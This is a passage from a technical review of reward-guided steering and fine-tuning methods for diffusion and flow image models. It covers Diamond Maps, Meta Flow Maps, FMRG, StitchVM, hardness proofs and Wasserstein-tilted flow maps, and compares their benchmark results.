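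A Posterior Diamond Map can also take the random steps that particle methods need. Stopping the map partway and averaging its output with x_t gives a slightly cleaner noisy image, with exactly the randomness of an SDE step. Generating a finished image and adding noise to it again accumulates errors. After 20 steps on small face images, re-noising gave an FID of 17.1, compared with 8.4 for stopping early.

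### Adding noise to an existing flow map

Weighted Diamond Maps need no new network. The sampler adds noise to x_t, returning it to an earlier, noisier stage, and then uses a standard flow map to jump to a clean image. Repeating this with different noise gives different clean images.

But these endings come from the wrong distribution. The added noise erases some of what x_t had already settled, so an ending may no longer be consistent with x_t. Holderrieth and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each ending's reward:

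r(x_0^k)/α − ‖x_t − a_t x_0^k‖² / (2b_t²)

The second part is higher when x_t is a plausible noisy version of the ending. Further corrections use the model's score at both noise levels. With all these corrections, the estimated gradient approaches the true one as the number of endings grows. In a demonstration that rewarded blueness, the uncorrected method turned nearly the whole image blue, while the corrected one kept it more realistic.

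The researchers used only part of this estimator in the text-to-image experiments. They weighted the endings by reward alone, because the correction terms grow with the number of values in the latent and outweigh the reward. They also rescaled the reward, consistency and score gradients to the same length before adding them. The proof therefore doesn't cover those experiments.

### What Diamond Maps gained

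Holderrieth and colleagues trained Posterior Diamond Maps on small images and on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The ImageNet model generated finished images in one step from images mixed with 80% noise, with an FID of 8.9. GLASS had an FID of 130.9 with one step and 7.3 with eight.

The next test was to restore ImageNet photographs shrunk 32-fold. DPS reached its best LPIPS distance, 0.614, at 144 network runs and worsened to 0.629 by about 1,000. The Diamond Map was slightly worse than DPS with few runs but reached 0.606 with the full 1,000. The gain is small and was measured on 64 images. In a particle test with a fixed budget, drawing more endings per particle improved ImageReward scores even though it meant using fewer particles.

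Weighted Diamond Maps steered text-to-image models with the four rewards used in ReNO. On SANA-Sprint, they raised GenEval from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds per image. Best-of-N reached 0.79 in 15 seconds and ReNO 0.81 in 30. Most of the gain came with just one ending per step, which gave 0.80. Four endings gave 0.83, and 32 gave no clear improvement over four.

A flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev benefited more from extra endings. Its GenEval score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with 64 endings at each of 10 guided steps, but each image took 483 seconds. Best-of-N took 703 seconds to reach 0.75. Part of the flow map's gain only recovered what distillation had lost, because the original FLUX.1-dev scored 0.68. The steered model's score for object position remained poor, at 0.25. Qwen-Image scored 0.87 overall in 35 seconds without steering, so a better base model helped more here than a better estimate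 of the value function.

### Meta Flow Maps

*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* independently proposed a network that draws random endings in one step. The maps are called "meta" because every noisy image has its own distribution of endings, and one network learns the flow maps for all of them.

A Meta Flow Map can learn directly from images, without an existing flow model. Training adds noise to a clean image twice, independently. The network receives one noisy copy as the fixed x_t and learns to denoise the other. Because both copies come from the same image, that image is a correct random draw from the clean images that could have produced x_t.

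The paper also gives an estimator that does not need the reward's gradient. It averages the endings themselves, weighted by w_k, and steers toward that average. In the harbour example, the target would be 84% woodblock print. This estimator works with any reward that returns a number, including a counting program. But on ImageNet it did much worse than the gradient-based estimator, and worse than a simple search that tries several next steps and keeps the one whose endings score best.

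A test on handwritten digits checked whether steering reaches the tilted distribution or only finds high rewards. The target was 10% ones, 10% threes, 20% fives, 20% sevens and 40% nines. DPS produced far too many nines. The Meta Flow Map came closer to these proportions as the number of endings grew.

The ImageNet experiment instead measured how high the reward could go. The prompt was for a high-quality photograph of a tabby cat, and the rewards were ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. Guidance with one random ending per step scored higher than the best of 1,000 ordinary images on all three. By the paper's count, which includes scoring and backward passes, guidance needed 1,250 network evaluations per image, compared with 251,000 for best-of-1,000. Scores from the reward models not used for steering did not fall, which is some evidence against reward hacking.

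This comparison covers one kind of animal and 128 images per method. The researchers also rescaled each push to the length of the base model's velocity, because the raw pushes were too large for the sampler's steps. The images therefore show that the reward can be raised efficiently, but they don't follow the tilted distribution at a known temperature.

### Following a single path

*How to Guide Your Flow* asks whether random endings are necessary at all. Its method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), gives up the tilted distribution as a target. It treats steering as a control problem, much as RB-Modulation does, and looks for pushes u_t that maximize

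r(x_0) − (α/2) ∫ ‖u_t‖² dt

Under an ODE, each path has one endpoint, so there is no need to average over possible endpoints. The exact steering term depends on where the steered path will end, which isn't yet known during sampling. When the steering is weak, the unsteered endpoint X_{t,0}(x_t) is a good substitute. The best steering term is then the reward's gradient at that point, backpropagated through the flow map and divided by α. Replacing the flow map's endpoint with the denoiser's average image in the same formula gives DPS.

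Flow map trajectory tilting is a 2025 particle method that looks ahead with a flow map. FMRG alternates between a jump along the flow map and one or more gradient steps. The results below are GenEval scores for flow maps distilled from FLUX.1-dev.

| Source | Method | Network evaluations | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holderrieth and colleagues | No steering | 25 | 0.57 |
| | Best-of-64 | 1,600 | 0.75 |
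| | Weighted Diamond Maps | 1,305 | 0.79 |
| *How to Guide Your Flow* | No steering | 8 | 0.67 |
| | Best-of-N | 128 | 0.76 |
| | Flow map trajectory tilting | 1,400 | 0.77 |
| | FMRG | 20 | 0.77 |
| | FMRG | 100 | 0.80 |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the unsteered scores differ by 0.10. They also differ on how much random endings help. In Holderrieth and colleagues' tests, guidance from a single deterministic ending peaked at 0.74, below Weighted Diamond Maps. FMRG, which also uses a single deterministic ending, reached 0.80 with a fraction of the evaluations. A well-tuned deterministic method may be enough to raise the score of one picture.

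The disadvantage is a loss of variety, which GenEval doesn't measure. The paper works out a case where the base distribution is a bell curve with variance 1, the reward is minus the squared distance from a target, and α = 1. The tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33. Solving the control problem exactly gives a variance of 0.06, and FMRG's approximation gives 0.002, so its samples are nearly identical. Stopping the guidance early restores much of the variety. With rewards trained on human preferences, guiding only the first quarter of the process also improved GenEval scores and reduced visible artifacts.

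FMRG can skip the backward pass through the flow map and apply the reward's gradient directly to the noisy image. This worked well for restoring damaged photographs, sometimes with only three evaluations. Skipping the backward pass tended to produce artifacts with neural-network rewards, because that pass removes changes that would make the picture unrealistic. When the researchers used Gram matrices to copy a style from a reference image, FMRG with the backward pass reproduced the style most faithfully while keeping the subject, and DPS failed to pick up the style. The evidence for that comparison is mainly example pictures.

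### Predicting the value without an ending

Dhariwal and Nichol's noisy-image classifier estimated a value function directly, but training a modern reward model that way would take far more data and compute. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (StitchVM) instead uses a small connecting layer to join parts of two existing networks. It takes the early layers of the diffusion model, which can process noisy latents, and the later layers of a reward model, which can turn visual features into a score.

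To decide where to join the diffusion model to the reward model, the researchers tested each pair of candidate layers. They measured how well a linear formula could convert the diffusion model's features for a noisy image into the reward model's features for the clean version. They joined the networks at the best match, then briefly trained the connecting layer and the reward model's remaining layers, without new human choices, to predict the clean image's score from its noisy latent.

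Because training minimizes squared error, StitchVM learns the average reward of the possible endings, without the exponential weighting. For the three harbour endings, the target would be 1.33 instead of 2.07. StitchVM uses the plain average because it made training more stable. The two values are close when the rewards differ little compared with α, but StitchVM undervalues a noisy image with a rare, excellent ending.

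The stitched version of HPSv3 matched human choices 84.5% of the time on latents that were half noise, compared with 85.5% for the original on clean images. At 90% noise, the match rate fell to 75.7%.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2 as the reward, replacing the usual gradient in DPS with StitchVM cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56 to 26 gigabytes. The ImageReward score, which was not used for guidance, rose from 0.96 to 1.22. In Feynman–Kac steering, StitchVM made it practical to try several next steps for each particle and keep the best. With four particles, this raised GenEval from 0.62 to 0.69, while best-of-N scored 0.63. StitchVM can also shorten fine-tuning by scoring unfinished images, so that generation can stop early. With it, the reinforcement-learning method DiffusionNFT reached similar scores in 85 GPU-hours instead of 192.

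### What still has to be trained

All of these methods can follow a new reward without fine-tuning the generator on it, but most need some other training first.

| Method | Training before first use | Training for each new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior Diamond Maps, Meta Flow Maps | A new network for each base model | None |
| Weighted Diamond Maps, FMRG | None if a flow map already exists | None |
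| StitchVM | None | About 10 GPU-hours at 512 by 512 pixels |

Training a random-ending map takes a moderate amount of extra compute if a developer already has a flow map. The ImageNet Meta Flow Map took 100,000 training iterations, on top of 400,000 for the flow map it started from and 4 million for the original flow model. It was a slightly worse generator than that flow map, with an FID of 1.97 in four steps against 1.51. Neither Holderrieth and colleagues nor Meta Flow Maps trained such a network for a large text-to-image model. Their evidence for random-ending maps comes from ImageNet and smaller datasets, and the FLUX and SANA-Sprint results all use existing deterministic maps.

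People who download those deterministic maps don't have to do the distillation themselves because another developer has already done it. Steering one also tilts the distilled model's distribution, including any faults that distillation introduced.

StitchVM has to be trained again for every reward model, and it can't convert a counting program, which has no layers to reuse. With HPSv2, it saves 36 seconds per image in DPS, so it makes up for its 10 GPU-hours of training after about 1,000 images if training and sampling use the same kind of GPU.

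Internal guidance moves the extra training into the base model. Developers train a middle layer to make its own, weaker prediction, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between that prediction and the final one, as in autoguidance but without a second model. This can improve image quality in general, but there is no reward that a user could change to steer the model toward woodblock prints or four cups.

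## From 2024: proofs of what steering can and cannot reach

Many inference-time methods would reach the reward-tilted distribution if they could draw unlimited endings or run unlimited particles. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) works out which distribution guidance reaches with the few endings that are practical to draw. It begins with a case that has an exact solution, so any error must come from the steering, not the base model or the reward.

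### Overshooting with a perfect reward

Suppose an image is a single number, the base distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − 2)², and α = 1. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(−(x − 2)²) and normalizing gives another bell curve, with mean 1.33 and variance 0.33. The mean stops short of 2 because the objective also penalizes divergence from the base model.

One-sample guidance draws one random ending at each step, as a Diamond Map can, and follows the gradient of that ending's reward. Over many small steps, the randomness averages out and only the systematic error remains. The table also includes FMRG, which uses a single deterministic ending.

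| Method | Mean | Variance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −5.00 |
| Exact tilt | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.78 |
| One-sample guidance | 2.15 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| FMRG | 1.91 | 0.002 | −0.01 |

Both methods produce higher rewards than the exact tilt because they lose more of the base model's variety than they should at the given temperature. A high average reward is therefore no evidence that a method samples correctly. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this trade of variety for reward "reward hacking", although the scorer here has no flaw to exploit.

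The error comes from taking the logarithm of an average. Say the possible endings of a noisy image have mean m and variance V. Up to a constant, the exact value function at α = 1 is

−(m − 2)² / (1 + 2V)

With only one ending, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves that ending's plain reward. Averaged over many draws, this is

−(m − 2)² − V

The second formula is steeper in m by a factor of 1 + 2V. Near pure noise, V is close to 1, so the push is about three times as strong as it should be. Halfway through, V is 0.5 and the push is twice as strong as it should be. The push is correct only at the end, when V is 0. In this example, DPS gives the same push as one-sample guidance, and the missing V is the omission Karan and colleagues found in DPS.

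The mean goes past the target of 2 because the push stops only when the average of the possible endings reaches 2, and the ODE carries the image farther out than that average. At the halfway point, the ODE's ending is 1.41 times as far from zero as the average. FMRG uses the ODE's ending instead of the average, so its mean never passes the target.

Drawing more endings helps slowly. With k endings, the push depends on their weighted average, which can't lie beyond the most extreme one. The most extreme of k draws from a bell curve grows only like √(log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k endings can move the final results by at most a multiple of this amount. Doubling this limit requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 endings to 4,096. Because the limit is on the size of the correction, it matters most when the error is large.

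### Damping the early pushes

Since the push is too strong by a known factor, the sampler can divide by it. In the straight-line noising of flow models, where σ = 1 is pure noise, this means replacing the temperature α with

α + 2V, where V = s²σ² / (σ² + (1 − σ)² s²)

and s² is the variance of the base distribution. In the example, the temperature starts at 3, falls to 2 halfway and ends at 1. This reward damping recovers the exact tilt, and it needs no extra runs of the network. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that it works for any bell curve with the same variance in every direction, when the reward is minus the squared distance from a target.

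A higher constant temperature can't correct both the mean and the variance. In the example, setting it to 1.82 corrects the variance but gives a mean of 1.54 instead of 1.33. Damping doesn't correct FMRG, because FMRG's error isn't a single factor that a schedule could divide out.

Practical samplers also make an opposite error. The theory requires so much fresh noise near the start that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. Samplers usually add less, for numerical stability, and skip the reweighting of the starting noise that would compensate. This leaves the mean too close to the base model's and the variance too large. The two errors partly offset each other, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that reducing the noise can't produce the exact tilt.

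### Choosing between groups of images

Real images come in groups, such as photographs and woodblock prints, with few images in between. To study this, Dandapanthula and Boffi used a base distribution made of two equally weighted bell curves far apart, centered at −5 and 5. The reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. At α = 0.2, the exact tilt puts 99.3% of the samples in the positive group.

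Gradient guidance succeeds 50% of the time, however many endings it draws. The reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient is zero and has no effect on sampling. Best-of-n compares finished samples and fails only if all n land in the wrong group, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation, guidance alone succeeded 50.2% of the time, best-of-4 93.1% and best-of-8 99.6%.

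No gradient-based method could use a flat reward, and smooth rewards can cause a milder version of the same problem. The exact value function gives exponentially more weight to a distant group if its reward is high, but a random ending usually falls in the group that the noisy image is already heading for, so its gradient mostly describes how to improve within that group. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the flat reward with a smooth bump at 3, guidance shifted samples toward the positive group, and best-of-n shifted them further.

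The even split also makes best-of-n look better than it is. If the good group had only 1% of the base probability, like the woodblock prints in the harbour example, best-of-8 would return a sample from it 8% of the time.

### Damping and best-of-n on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then steered FLUX.1-dev, using a Diamond Map to draw the endings. One reward was brightness inside a circle at the top right minus brightness elsewhere. Undamped guidance raised this reward by removing the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept the welder. When the reward was blueness, undamped guidance washed out a fox's orange fur. Damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue but left the fox orange. With ImageReward, an archaeologist's brush was missing under undamped guidance but visible under damped guidance.

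In these examples, damping matched or beat guidance with eight endings, which took about three times as long per image. But the evidence is a few pictures per prompt, and the researchers chose s and the guidance strength for each prompt. They also rescaled every push to the same length before applying the strength, so the formula no longer guarantees the exact tilt.

One test of selection used a prompt describing a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the word was clearly visible. The table shows the average probability this model assigned to "yes", estimated from 20 images per method.

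| Method | One image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one ending | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight endings | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance, one ending | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Undamped guidance with one ending made the sign less legible than no guidance. Damping removed the harm, but the best of four unguided images scored higher than a single damped one. When each method's best of 16 images was chosen, the differences between methods were smaller than the uncertainty. For this prompt, nearly all the improvement came from trying several starting noises.

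### Rewards that make exact sampling hard

The overshoot is a fault in one family of methods on an easy problem. Other proofs address whether any method could sample from the tilted distribution quickly. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, studied the restoration of damaged or partly hidden images. In the title, "diffusion posterior sampling" means the task in general, not only the method called DPS.

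The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes they exist. Suppose each "image" contains a random string s in one half and f(s) in the other, where f is a one-way function. Such images are easy to generate by picking s and computing f(s). But if the half containing s is hidden, the sampler can restore it only by recovering s from f(s), which is hard because f is one-way.

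A diffusion network must also be able to learn the base model. Gupta and colleagues therefore encoded each bit of f(s) in the fine spacing of a number's possible values. High noise hides the spacing, so the numbers look like an ordinary bell curve, but at low noise the network can read the spacing directly. A network of reasonable size can denoise these images accurately at every noise level, so ordinary generation is fast even though restoration is slow.

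The simplest exact method is to generate images until one matches the visible part, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, Gupta and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. This limit also applies to particle methods, which need an impractically large number of particles in these cases.

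Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, looked for the boundary between easy and hard rewards. Linear rewards are always easy. If r(x)/α is a weighted sum of the pixel values with weights v, the score of the tilted distribution at time t is

v/a_t + ∇ log p_t(x_t + (b_t²/a_t) v)

For a linear reward, the sampler shifts the noisy image, evaluates the base model's score there and adds a constant. It doesn't need a value function or trial completions of the image. Blueness is a linear reward for a model that works directly on pixels, but not for a latent model such as FLUX, because the decoder is not linear.

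Quadratic rewards can be easy or hard, depending on their sign. A reward that grows with the squares of features, such as u²/2 for a feature u, is easy if it involves only a few of them. The exponential of u²/2 equals the average of exp(zu) over z drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the tilted distribution is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm picks a z with the right probability and then samples from that linear tilt. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and Moitra and colleagues show that the problem becomes hard without a limit on that number.

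Sampling can be hard even with a single feature if the reward falls with the square of that feature. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 split into 3 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers. In the proof, the base model assigns each number to a group by a coin toss, and the reward is a negative multiple of the squared difference between the two sums. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on equal splits. A fast sampler would therefore give a fast way to solve the partition problem and every other problem in the large class known as NP.

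The numbers in this proof can be exponentially large, and partition is easy when they are small. Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that the proof therefore doesn't rule out a sampler whose running time grows with the size of the reward's coefficients, though they think one is unlikely to exist.

### What a worst-case proof means for real images

These proofs rule out a method that is fast and accurate for every base model and every reward, but they don't identify which real tasks are hard. The reward −(x − 2)² falls with the square of a feature, like the reward in the partition proof, but the tilt has a simple formula when the base distribution is a bell curve. The difficulty comes from combining a reward with a base distribution that encodes a hard computational problem, and nobody has shown that the distribution of photographs encodes one.

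Karan and colleagues note that existing methods restore faces very well because faces contain a lot of redundancy. On ImageNet pictures with large hidden boxes, the results are unrealistic. This could be because the task is hard or just because the methods are weak, but ReGuidance improves the results, which suggests that the methods were at least part of the problem.

Karan and colleagues also propose the more modest goal of producing one realistic image with a high reward, instead of sampling faithfully from the whole distribution. This removes the need to get every proportion right, but the worst case remains hard because one correct restoration is enough to break the code and one equal split is enough to solve the partition problem.

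The algorithms for linear and quadratic rewards assume a perfect denoiser. A real denoiser's errors are small on average over the base model's images, but steering can lead to noisy images that are rare under the base model, where the errors may be much larger. The algorithms also don't cover neural scorers such as HPSv2, which are neither linear nor quadratic.

### Moving images instead of reweighting them

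The tilted distribution is the answer to a particular question, in which the KL divergence measures the distance from the base model. A second paper by the same authors, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), compares this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move to turn one distribution into another. The best distribution under this measure is the Wasserstein tilt. To sample from it, draw an image x from the base model and replace it with the image y that maximizes

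r(y) − α c(x, y)

where c is the cost of moving from x to y, for example the squared distance. In the one-number example with α = 1, every x moves halfway to 2. The result has mean 1 and variance 0.25.

Switching from KL to Wasserstein also changes which rewards are easy. Under Wasserstein, if the reward has the shape of a single hill, finding the best y is a standard optimization problem with a fast solution. The reward in the partition proof has this shape, so it is easy under Wasserstein even though it is hard under KL. Rewards that curve upward can be handled under KL if they depend on only a few features. Moitra and colleagues cover such a reward with a set of linear ones, sample from the mixture of linear tilts, and reject some samples to correct the difference.

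However, Wasserstein alignment does not solve the partition problem. It moves each sample until the two sums are nearly equal, which leaves numbers partly in one group and partly in the other. The penalty depends on how far a sample moves, not on whether the base model would produce the result.

In another of their examples, the base distribution has two equal groups, around −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. Reweighting at α = 1 puts 89% of the samples in the group at 2. Transport at α = 0.15 keeps the groups equal but moves the left one to 0, in the gap between the original two. The range from −0.7 to 0.7 contains about 3% of the samples both under the base model and after reweighting, but 48% after transport. If the two groups were red cars and blue cars, the samples in the gap would be purple cars.

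Transporting samples can produce good images that are extremely rare in the base model or missing from it, which reweighting can't do in practice. But transport may change the proportions among images with equal reward, while reweighting preserves them. For example, if harbours and mountains in woodblock style score the same, reweighting keeps the base model's ratio between them.

### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

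In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a fine-tuning method, Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps. Its penalty comes from the control problem that FMRG solves approximately during sampling, which penalizes every push away from the base model's ODE. For each starting noise, the goal is the finished image with the best balance of reward and penalty.

In the one-number example, the exact solution maps a starting noise z to 1.52 + 0.24z. Its outputs vary much less than under the KL tilt at α = 1, but the two penalties have different units, so equal values of α don't mean equal strength.

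Training repeats the following steps:

1. Jump from random noise to a noisy image x_t with the current flow map.
2. Jump to a random later time, record the size of the push there, then jump to the finished image.
3. Estimate the value of x_t from the reward of the finished image, minus the cost of the recorded push multiplied by the time remaining.
4. Use the gradient of this estimate as the target for the push at x_t, and train the flow map to stay consistent with its new velocities.

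One random time is enough for an unbiased estimate. Each path has a single ending, so the estimate avoids the logarithm of an average that causes overshoot in one-sample guidance. The jumps also avoid simulating the full path, which saves most of the computation.

Mammadov and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map on HPSv2 and compared the result with Flow-GRPO and with Adjoint Matching, which uses reward gradients to train toward the KL tilt. Each method had about 48 GPU-hours. The last column measures how much images differ from one another.

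| Model | Steps | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 21.06 | 0.67 | 0.426 |
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 21.58 | 1.00 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.21 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.38 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 4 | 0.401 | 22.97 | 1.38 | 0.250 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 50 | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.42 | 0.217 |

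The new method did as well in 4 steps as in 50, and PickScore and ImageReward rose along with the trained score. It reached Adjoint Matching's best HPSv2 score with 47 times less compute and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. The 280-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds because Flow-GRPO had improved only slightly within this budget. Neither figure includes the compute used to distill the flow map. Variety at 4 steps fell by about 40%.

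On ImageNet, the method had the highest one-step HPSv2 score, 0.319. VFM, a rival that trains a one-step generator together with a network that adjusts its noise, scored 0.307 but did better on PickScore and ImageReward. The ImageNet and text-to-image runs skipped the backward pass through the flow map when computing the reward's gradient. This worked better in practice, but the proof that training finds the best solution doesn't cover it. Mammadov and colleagues changed the goal and the training algorithm together, so their results don't separate the benefit of moving images from the benefit of faster training.

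Some methods also use transport for training but still build their targets from reward-tilted distributions. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) moves samples in small steps with a penalty on distance, and *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) uses transport to update a one-step generator.
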